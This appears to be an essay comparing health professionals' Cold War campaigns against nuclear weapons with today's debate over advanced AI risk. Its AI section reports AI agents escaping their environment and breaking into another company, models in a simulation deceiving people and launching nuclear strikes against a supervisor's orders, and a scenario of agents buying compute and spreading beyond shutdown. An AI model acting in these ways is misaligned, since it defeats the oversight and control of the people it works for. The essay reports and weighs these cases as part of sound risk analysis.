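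The Soviet moratorium failed to end testing on both sides. The United States kept testing, and in December 1986 a group of senior Soviet officials proposed announcing that the Soviet Union would test again after the first American explosion of the new year (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. By September it had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

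The scientists' monitoring project lasted longer, and their influence on it is much easier to trace. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July with instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, which made it easier to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

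In August the US House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. They are judging their own project, but the timing is consistent with their claim, and a congressional aide who attended the Moscow workshop worked on the measure. The Senate took six more years to agree. An October 1992 law stopped American tests and ordered the government to negotiate a full ban, which led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

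This project also probably achieved something that would not have happened otherwise, because a private group could go where neither government would send its own people. Reagan's government did not want a test ban, so it had no reason to send seismologists to verify one, and earlier Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors.

Evangelista argues that a small number of scientists could achieve this in a dictatorship because the Soviet system was closed but highly centralised. Very few people could reach the leader, but senior scientists were among them, and once he agreed, his officials carried out the decision. American scientists could speak freely but had to compete with many other groups. After 1989, Soviet campaigners gained more freedom but lost much of their influence, because the leader could no longer simply impose what they had persuaded him to do.

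### The INF Treaty

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles, and huge crowds protested in European capitals. In 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The 1987 treaty was a version of that offer.

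In *Beyond two-level games*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1993) traces the offer to the protests. He argues that domestic groups can shape what governments negotiate about, even without a seat at the talks. In this case the protesters pressed European governments, which pressed Washington, and they also strengthened one side of the argument inside Reagan's administration. Knopf interviewed 23 American officials about arms control, and 17 brought up the INF talks or European pressure without prompting. He also found support in the memoirs of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who blamed the Soviet Union for manipulating Western opinion. Weinberger had no wish to flatter the protesters, so his account is better evidence of their influence than Gorbachev's is of the doctors'. According to the US State Department's own history, *Milestones*, European public opinion "proved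 decisive" in persuading NATO governments to support the zero option.

At the time, the protesters did not get what they wanted. Some of Reagan's officials liked the zero option because they expected Moscow to refuse it. The British historian and campaigner E. P. Thompson answered the offer with "yes, but MORE". The first Pershing missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

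Those missiles then gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Gorbachev described the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, as "a gun pressed to our temple". In January 1986 he proposed a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, and its first stage included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton show that the plan came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few colleagues on the General Staff, who had drafted it by the summer of 1985. They hoped to remove American nuclear weapons from Europe while keeping the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. So the protests probably helped to get the zero option proposed, and the Soviet Union probably accepted it partly because of the deployment that the protesters had failed to stop.

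Other American pressure worked less well. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would agree to arms cuts only if Reagan also accepted limits on his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defence in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Zubok finds no evidence that SDI made Soviet leaders panic. Soviet designers thought they could counter it for about a tenth of its cost to the Americans.

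In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the INF talks from the rest of the arms negotiations. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, had suggested something similar in April 1985, when he told an audience in Moscow that political support for SDI would disappear if both sides began to disarm. But Gorbachev still insisted on a single package eighteen months later, so Stone's advice was at most one influence among several. Politburo notes from the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, give more direct evidence of Gorbachev's motive. He told his colleagues that untying the package and cutting 1,000 of their most powerful missiles would make the biggest impression on public opinion abroad. Most claims of influence lack this kind of record, and it supports Knopf and Wittner's emphasis on public pressure more than it supports claims about any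 particular group of experts.

Brooks and Wohlforth think the Soviet Union would have retreated in any case. By their figures, defence took 15 to 20% of the Soviet economy in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Most of the hardliners they studied accepted that the arms race had to end. Dmitry Yazov, a defence minister who later joined the coup against Gorbachev, said the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose NATO. The hardliners' agreement is persuasive because they wanted to blame Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse and so had good reason to claim that the country could have continued the arms race.

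The economic argument explains why Moscow wanted to retreat, but it explains less well what Moscow signed. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that ideas may account for the more detailed decisions. Zubok gives at least as much weight to Gorbachev's reform plans and personality as to the antinuclear movement. He also stresses the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which weakened Soviet pride in nuclear technology.

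None of these historians traces the treaty's detailed terms to a professional campaign. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) attributes the largest late changes to American demands. One of these changes was Gorbachev's agreement to destroy the Oka, a new missile that his generals wanted to keep. IPPNW avoided positions on specific government policies, so it offered negotiators no treaty text to borrow. Physicists have a slightly better claim to influence. Evangelista counts Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection among the campaigners' full or partial successes. The seismologists reached Kazakhstan in 1986, before the Soviet government first accepted such inspections in an arms control agreement later that year, but nobody has produced a document linking the two events.

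### How strong is the evidence?

The table rates the evidence that campaigners had an effect, not the size of the effect.

| Case | Public concern | What governments discussed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Strong, for scientists and doctors | Moderate; the missile crisis explains the timing | Weak; the inspection dispute set the limits |
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | Moderate; Gorbachev was courting an existing antinuclear public | Moderate for the halt itself, strong for outside monitoring | No treaty at the time; moderate for the American law of 1992 |
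| INF Treaty, 1987 | Strong for the mass movement; nobody has isolated the doctors' share | Strong for the zero option, through mass protest | Weak |

Doctors were most effective at making people worry about nuclear war, where their training was also most relevant. The clearest effect on policy came from a few physicists and seismologists, who offered governments a specific way to check whether a promise was being kept. Their success also depended on having a Soviet leader who would listen, which was outside their control.

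## Where did the professions fail on nuclear weapons, and why?

Most doctors never joined a campaign against nuclear weapons. *Another Nobel Controversy* (Wittner, 2009) reports that Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) claimed some 37,000 members in 1985. The United States had more than half a million doctors at the time, so even if every member was a doctor, more than nine in ten doctors had not joined.

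### Neutrality and complicity

Some doctors and other health workers had helped the nuclear programme directly. *Medical profession and nuclear war* describes their work at the laboratories where the United States built its first bombs, and their part in medical studies after the attacks on Japan. Medical associations later helped to plan civil defence, so an association could consider itself neutral on nuclear weapons while helping the government prepare for nuclear war.

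According to the same history, organised medicine's close ties to government held doctors back, as did the demands of seeing patients and the tension many doctors felt between science and politics. These pressures could hold back even doctors who did not support the bomb. A busy doctor could leave the subject to the medical association, and the association could leave it to the government, each believing they were behaving responsibly.

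The usual defence is that an official body speaks for members of every political opinion. Leaning (1991), who edited PSR's journal, gave a better one, writing that a doctor's ethics are strong but "quite narrow", and cannot be the only guide in political situations with few good options. Under the Hippocratic Oath, doctors put the individual patient first, but the oath doesn't cover whether a hospital should prepare beds for wounded soldiers or refuse in the hope of making war less likely.

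Leaning's point is a good reason for a medical association to say nothing about a particular missile or treaty, but not about whether hospitals could cope, which is a medical question. The Boston doctors published their answer in 1962, but the American Medical Association did not resolve to inform the public about the subject until December 1981.

### The Atomic Scientists' Association

The Atomic Scientists' Association, which had a unanimity rule and members in government posts, stayed cautious until it dissolved in 1959. Laucht's history suggests that this caution earned it little trust.

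The association had tried to stay out of politics, but in 1946 it supported the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control. The plan let the United States continue its own weapons research, and the Soviet Union rejected it, so the association ended up on one side of the main dispute of the early Cold War. An American official thanked it for agreeing with US policy on nearly all the basic points. In London, a Foreign Office official complained about scientists who "launch out as prophets" in international politics.

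By the summer of 1948 the idea of international control was practically dead. The association called for it once more, in a statement it sent to the prime minister, the UN secretary-general and the Soviet representative on the UN's atomic energy commission. *The Economist* found the statement "platitudinous" and *Nature* called it "lamentably weak". The council included both supporters and critics of the government, and a vague statement was probably the most they could all accept.

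The Atomic Scientists' Association had reasons to work this way. Its members on the government's advisory committee could promote its aims there, and an open quarrel might have split a group with only about 140 full members. But the members could not agree on what to ask for, so their access was of little use. The association failed more because it was vague than because it was neutral. The British Medical Association was just as careful about weapons policy in 1983, yet it embarrassed the government by disputing a specific claim, the official estimate of casualties.

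Many of the association's members continued their efforts through the Pugwash conferences, where they met the Soviet scientists whom the association had kept at a distance while Stalin was alive.

### Chazov and Sakharov

Soviet members gave International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) much of its access but also exposed it to its most damaging attack. After the Nobel committee announced that IPPNW had won the 1985 peace prize, critics brought up a 1973 letter attacking Andrei Sakharov, which IPPNW's Soviet co-president, Yevgeny Chazov, had signed. Sakharov had estimated the harm from fallout and had since become the best-known Soviet dissident. He had won the peace prize in 1975, and by 1985 the Soviet government had kept him in internal exile for more than five years.

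Wittner reports that the *Wall Street Journal* headed its editorial "The Nobel Peace Fraud" and that the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked the committee to withdraw the prize. A German television interviewer asked the committee's secretary whether any government had made such a request before. He replied that Hitler had objected to a prize for a German pacifist in 1935, and Kohl's government dropped the matter. Peace Magazine's *The Friendship of Two Heart Doctors* quotes another headline, "KGB wins Nobel Peace Prize". Some of the charges were absurd, including one that Chazov had invented the AIDS virus, but the letter was real.

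Reporters were pressing Chazov about Sakharov at a press conference in Oslo when a Soviet television journalist, Lev Novikov, collapsed with a heart attack. Chazov, Lown and other doctors in the room resuscitated him. Time reported that sceptics thought the collapse might have been staged, a suggestion Lown called "perverse". Lown told the reporters they had just seen a parable of the movement, in which Soviet and American doctors forget their differences when a life is in danger. The episode won IPPNW a good deal of sympathy but left the question about Sakharov unanswered.

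Chronicles, a conservative American magazine, argued that the Kremlin had authorised the letter, if not written it. This is plausible, and it helps explain both sides of the dispute. If Chazov signed what his government wanted, he was a poor witness on Soviet policy. But a Soviet doctor who had refused could probably never have put American doctors on Soviet television or taken Lown to meet Gorbachev. Chazov also took some risk. According to Wittner, Communist Party conservatives disliked his work with IPPNW, but he was safe from them because he treated the country's ageing leaders.

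IPPNW's single-issue rule made the problem worse because it left the American members with no agreed way to object to the treatment of Sakharov. Western critics could take the members' silence for approval.

IPPNW kept growing after the affair and had more than 200,000 members in 61 countries by late 1988, according to Wittner. The affair more likely did harm among conservatives, whose support mattered because treaties need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate.

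### Attention after the Cold War

Medical activism has usually followed fear of nuclear war. The 1985 social history found that activism grew when government policies made nuclear war seem more likely, as in the early 1960s and early 1980s. The end of the Cold War removed most of that fear but left tens of thousands of warheads.

PSR had already begun working on other subjects. Leaning listed the economy, health care, education, drugs and AIDS, and in 1990 the group adopted the environment as a major focus. "Finally, our declared mission has fallen in step with our name," she wrote. In Britain, the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons merged with the older Medical Association for the Prevention of War in 1992 to form Medact, which also worked on many issues.

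Fading fear cannot be the whole explanation, because the British campaign began adding social inequality, public health and foreign aid to its agenda in 1984, when fear of nuclear war was still high. That year the British Medical Association called for governments to move money from defence to health, and doctors who argued that weapons took money from hospitals were bound to become interested in the hospitals too.

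Medical journal editors also lost interest in nuclear weapons. From 1983 *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, had marked the anniversary of Hiroshima each August with an issue on the subject. In 2010 David Wolfe and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, admitted in an editorial that their journal had published nothing remotely relevant to the health threat of nuclear weapons for more than a decade. They called this complacency "a serious error". In 2014 the world still had more than 17,000 warheads.

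Doctors can reasonably reply that AIDS was killing millions of people in those years and nuclear weapons were killing nobody. An individual doctor who changed causes in 1992 may well have done more good. The profession as a whole is harder to defend, because it had enough members to work on both and because the work is difficult to restart. The World Health Organization, for example, could not resume its studies of nuclear war until its member states voted for them again. The campaign groups at least survived the quiet years, and IPPNW was able to start the campaign for a ban treaty in 2006.

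### The dispute over nuclear winter

In the 1980s several groups of scientists warned that a large war could cause a "nuclear winter". Doctors took up the idea quickly, and Leaning wrote in 1991 that a consensus about its effects was developing.

Later studies also estimated the effects of smaller wars. IPPNW's famine estimate for a war between India and Pakistan relied on a 2007 calculation by the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues, in which fires lifted five million tons of soot high into the atmosphere and cooled the world by an average of 1.3°C. For a war between the United States and Russia, Robock's group estimated 150 million tons of soot and 8°C of cooling.

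Some doctors rejected all of this, including Physicians for Civil Defense, an American group that promotes preparation for war and disasters. Its *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* (2015) called nuclear winter "debunked and discredited long ago", and cited a lecture by the novelist Michael Crichton. It also said that PSR's casualty figures assumed nobody would take protective measures, credited deterrence with keeping the peace, and blamed PSR for destroying the American civil defence programme.

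The claim about protective measures is wrong for the 1962 papers, which took shelters into account. It is stronger for places far from an explosion, where people can avoid much of the fallout by staying indoors for the first days. PSR and its critics agreed about what had happened to civil defence. Leaning listed the end of Crisis Relocation Planning, a Reagan-era scheme to evacuate cities, among the victories of PSR and its allies. Both sides had a motive to exaggerate PSR's role, because PSR wanted credit and its critics wanted someone to blame.

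Congress ordered a review of the climate science in 2021, as Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains. The result was the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by a committee of scientists from many fields. To predict a famine, researchers have to get through a chain of estimates:

1. how many weapons explode, and on what targets
2. how much burns, and how much soot the fires produce
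3. how much soot rises above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years
4. how far temperature, sunlight and rainfall fall
5. how much food farmers can still grow
6. how governments and markets share out what is left

The committee found major uncertainties at every stage, with relatively large ones for fires and soot and near the end of the chain, where the outcome depends on human decisions. These uncertainties also compound. If three quantities are each uncertain by a factor of three, multiplying them gives a result that is uncertain by a factor of 27. The National Academies therefore want research agencies to run different climate models and compare the results. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the Academies also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

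Nuclear winter has not been debunked, but its details are less certain than campaigners have sometimes implied. Famine after a regional nuclear war is a serious possibility, though IPPNW's figure of two billion people at risk is a single estimate based on one set of assumptions. The doctors' original argument does not depend on nuclear winter, because burn victims would overwhelm a city's hospitals whatever happened to the climate.

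Research on food may challenge the doctors' argument more than Crichton did. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, an overview by a researcher at ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, argues that the long-term effects would depend crucially on how the food system adapted. Foods produced without normal harvests might replace part of the lost supply, although the evidence is still thin and the author wants field trials. If that is right, preparation could save many people in countries far from the fighting, and "no treatment, so prevent" would be true of the bombed cities but not of the whole world.

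The UN's scientific panel on nuclear war is studying the same questions. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and Britain voted against creating it. China voted in favour and the other nuclear-armed states abstained.

### Nuclear weapons in 2026

The doctors wanted governments to abolish nuclear weapons, and governments have not done so. Nine states have them. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives the totals for January 2026. (SIPRI is a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals.)

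| Warheads, January 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| Deployed on missiles at high alert | 2,100–2,200 |

Each row is part of the one above it. The total number of warheads is about 83% below its mid-1980s peak, which is evidence against calling the campaigns a complete failure. But the total is still shrinking only because Russia and the United States dismantle old warheads faster than all nine nuclear states deploy new ones, and SIPRI expects this to reverse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use has already risen by about 130 in a year. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said he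 had ordered an increase in France's arsenal and would stop publishing its size.

Spending on nuclear weapons is rising faster than the number of weapons, because all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) estimates that they spent $119 billion in 2025, 19% more than the year before. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) puts the United States' share at $69.2 billion. At the 2025 rate, the nine governments spend as much in about a minute and a half as the World Health Organization's new study of nuclear war costs over four years.

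New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated. President Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Reports at the time described an informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed that agreement with little optimism about what might follow. The six months passed without negotiations. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", because experts would need a long time to work out the details (DeCamp, 2026,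 *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

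Doctors spent decades trying to persuade governments that nobody could win a nuclear war. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers now say so together while modernising their arsenals. They can do both without contradicting themselves because they believe the weapons prevent nuclear war.

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) reject that belief. Their review conference ended with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. In 2018 the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises said jointly that they would not support, sign or ratify the TPNW, and argued that it could undermine the NPT. But the NPT requires them to negotiate towards disarmament, and in May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document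 for the third time in a row.

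## How does advanced AI differ from nuclear war in evidence and expertise?

When doctors first wrote about nuclear war, nobody disputed that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Governments had tested the weapons and published measurements of the blast and heat, and doctors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had treated people with burns and radiation sickness. Doctors and officials disagreed mainly about how likely a war was and which policies would prevent one.

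People who study catastrophic AI risk also disagree about how the harm would happen. They disagree much less about a pandemic that someone makes with AI help than about loss of control, because epidemics are familiar and only the AI's contribution is new. Many arguments about loss of control start from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. AI companies are starting to pursue this, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The Boston doctors could look up how far from an explosion buildings would collapse, but no comparable table exists for self-improving AI.

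Campaigners against nuclear testing could measure strontium-90 in children's teeth. Belfield noticed that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had no such measurements, and would have none of the humanitarian impact until armies used the weapons. Evidence on loss of control of advanced AI is even harder to get, because by definition people could not easily recover from the first full example and study it.

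Measurement also helped governments check treaties. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that trained experts on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard. Nobody has an equivalent test that detects a harmful outcome from an AI system in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that all AI experts would accept.

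### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers seem to give very different pictures of the danger, partly because the organisers asked different questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey that asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is over 800 million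 people today.

| Survey | Answers collected | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,321 answers) | 2023 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (4,260 researchers) | June–July 2024 | Greatest single worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

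The 3% figure does not contradict the others. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because misinformation is already happening. Similarly, most doctors in 1985 would probably have named heart disease or cancer, rather than nuclear war, as their greatest worry about their patients' health. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that existential risk does not dominate researchers' concerns, but they did not measure how likely researchers think it is.

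They deliberately did not ask researchers for the odds of extinction. In their view, the question treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. This is a fair criticism. Sir Douglas Black made a similar one when he told doctors that they had no special mandate to advise on preventing war. Being able to train a language model does not make someone an expert on how governments will respond to it. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and they need some estimate, however rough, to do that.

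LEAP's results suggest that the experts are not simply alarmed by their own work. LEAP also asked about a much smaller event: AI killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

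These estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers, and about 4% of them are in the final sample. At the Harvard event, audience members put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50% on average before the speakers began, three times the mean in the 2023 survey. People who spend an evening at an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

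The older surveys are also out of date, whereas a 1962 survey of physicists would still have been current in 1964. Researchers who answered in the summer of 2024 had not seen agents that could do a week's work. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favour that policy while thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

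### The sceptics and the worried

Sceptics often describe AI as a "normal technology", a phrase that O'Donovan and colleagues take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, AI's effects depend on how people use it, and businesses and governments take years to change how they work, however quickly the models improve. That leaves time to notice and correct problems. Some of LEAP's forecasters similarly argued that smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

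Sceptics used to make a simpler argument, that current methods would soon stop working. In an earlier survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, so sceptics can no longer rely on models being bad at difficult reasoning. The argument about slow adoption still holds, because a proof does not give an AI system control of a power station. It applies less to AI research, where the companies that build the models can adopt them at once.

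Many people at those companies are worried too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate halt.

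*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a stronger statement from September by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) cites an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, on one way this might happen. AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks where nobody could shut them down.

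AI systems have already acted against their operators' intentions on a small scale. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its development work as a result. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 experiment with twelve language models in simulated settings. The models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, including launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. A sceptic can reasonably reply that a simulated war is a poor guide to a real one, and that OpenAI was able to respond to the escape. But a sceptic who makes these objections still accepts that AI systems sometimes act against their operators' intentions. The remaining dispute is whether they could do so on a scale that nobody could reverse.

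The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the AI systems of 2025 were not capable of causing a loss of control, but reported that developers could not rule out biological misuse.

Disagreements about each part of the argument can compound into a much larger one about the conclusion. Suppose loss of control requires that AI systems become sufficiently capable, act against human intentions, and defeat attempts to stop them. A sceptic who gives each of these a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at a 0.8% chance of losing control. A worried colleague who gives each an 80% chance arrives at 51%. Their estimates differ by a factor of four at each step and 64 overall, and they can't settle the disagreement by direct observation, as doctors might by examining a patient.

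### The doctors' argument applied to AI

The doctors of 1962 reasoned that because they could not treat the victims of a nuclear attack, they had a duty to help prevent one. The table applies each step of their argument to the two AI scenarios.

| Step | Nuclear attack | Pandemic made with AI help | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors could do nothing meaningful for most victims | True of a large attack | Depends on the disease, and doctors can estimate it | Depends on what the AI system does, which is in dispute |
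| Prevention is the only effective therapy | Follows | Partly true, since vaccines and isolation work after an outbreak begins | Follows if nobody can regain control |
| Prevention is part of doctors' work | Disputed | Long accepted for epidemics | Disputed |
| Doctors have a duty to help prevent it | Gives a goal but no policy | Gives a goal and some medical policies | Gives a goal, but any policy depends on AI forecasts |

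Doctors can test the claim that treatment would fail in the pandemic, much as their predecessors tested it for Boston. Suppose a new virus infects 30% of the people in a city of three million with 9,000 hospital beds. If one infected person in ten needs a bed for ten days, the hospitals have to provide 900,000 days of care. Over three months, patients would fill an average of 10,000 beds a day, more than the city has. Over a year, they would fill about 2,500, which the hospitals might manage by postponing other work. So the claim is false for this virus if people can slow its spread.

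A worse virus could make the claim true. If half of those infected needed a bed, the city would need 50,000 beds over three months and more than 12,000 over a year, even before any nurses or doctors fell ill. These numbers are invented, but epidemiologists have real ones for influenza, smallpox and COVID-19, and can say which diseases would overwhelm which hospitals without relying on a theory about AI.

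The argument that prevention is the only useful response is weaker for a pandemic than for a nuclear bomb, because vaccines, masks and isolation can save people after an epidemic has started, which gives doctors more to do. Hospitals that refused the Pentagon's plan feared that preparing for nuclear war would make it seem acceptable, but few people think that stockpiling masks encourages pandemics. The same preparations would also help against a natural disease.

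Doctors can support better vaccines without any view on AI, but a doctor who wants limits on AI models has to show that the models make a deliberate pandemic more likely. Microbiologists can judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory, and researchers can test whether novices do better with the model than without it. These experiments are difficult, and each new model may change the result, but they make claims about pandemic risk far easier to examine than most claims about loss of control.

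Doctors cannot estimate how many people a loss of control over AI would injure until someone tells them what the AI system does. If it cuts off the electricity, they can work out how long hospital generators would last and which patients would die first. If it releases a virus, they can use the calculation above. But these estimates cover only the effects of a power cut or a virus. Whether an AI system would cause either is a question about AI, and the experts are divided on it.

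The definition of loss of control can make the argument for prevention look stronger than it is. Loss of control is defined as very hard or impossible to reverse, so it almost follows that prevention is the only remedy. A doctor who says so is relying on the definition rather than on medical knowledge. The 1962 paper was persuasive because it used counts of beds, doctors and minutes to show that treatment would fail. A statement that applied the same conclusion to loss of control without a similar count would carry much less authority.

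None of this makes loss of control less likely or less serious. Doctors, like any other citizens, can still say that society should prevent a catastrophe with a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they would be relying on other people's estimate of that chance.

### Companies, benefits and speed

Governments built nuclear weapons, so campaigners knew whom to persuade. Advanced AI is being built by private companies that compete for customers and status. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that technology companies disagree about whether to coordinate a slowdown. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a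 slowdown* (2026) thinks a coordinated slowdown could be harder to arrange than the arms treaties of the Cold War.

The number of developers may also change. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, asked 350 experts what they expected of AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced systems, and 54% expected that dozens of countries and other groups would. A profession could concentrate on a handful of companies if only a few actors can develop these systems. If dozens can, an agreement with those companies would leave out most of the developers, much as the TPNW leaves out the nuclear-armed states.

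AI also has large benefits, so opposing it has more drawbacks than opposing the bomb did. Slower AI progress could delay new drugs, whereas doctors who opposed the bomb were not asking patients to give up a treatment. Among the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% in a separate survey of the British public. Doctors who warn about AI may therefore find the public easier to convince than AI researchers, but they will have to say which uses they would restrict.

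AI changes quickly, which affects the evidence as well as the politics. The Boston calculation was still useful twenty years later because neither the bombs nor the burns had changed in a way that helped victims. A finding that an AI model cannot help a novice make a virus applies only to that model. Fujimoto and Benz, following the former diplomat Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, add that AI may have changed by the time governments finish negotiating about it.

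Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a tool many doctors use at work. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, want hospitals to estimate how often patients come to serious harm after an encounter that involved AI. ("P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe.) They worry that doctors will trust wrong answers, that experienced doctors will lose their skills and that students will never acquire them. They also worry that many hospitals could fail in the same way at once because they depend on one company's model. They describe the evidence as early and often drawn from retrospective studies or invented cases.

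This work could give doctors direct experience of AI and their own data about its failures, neither of which they had for nuclear weapons in 1962. But most of this evidence is about small, repeated harms. A hospital could keep excellent records of the mistakes AI makes in reading scans and learn nothing from them about a system that resists being shut down. The risk of many hospitals failing at once is more relevant, because it concerns how far a vital service depends on AI that it cannot easily replace.

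### Does self-interest discredit a warning?

The doctors who campaigned against nuclear war had little to gain financially, and PSR's founders turned down paid consulting. Professionals who warn about AI, by contrast, may be protecting their jobs. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March by a broad coalition, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA (the union of American screen actors and broadcasters) and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of US unions). All of them represent people whose work AI could replace.

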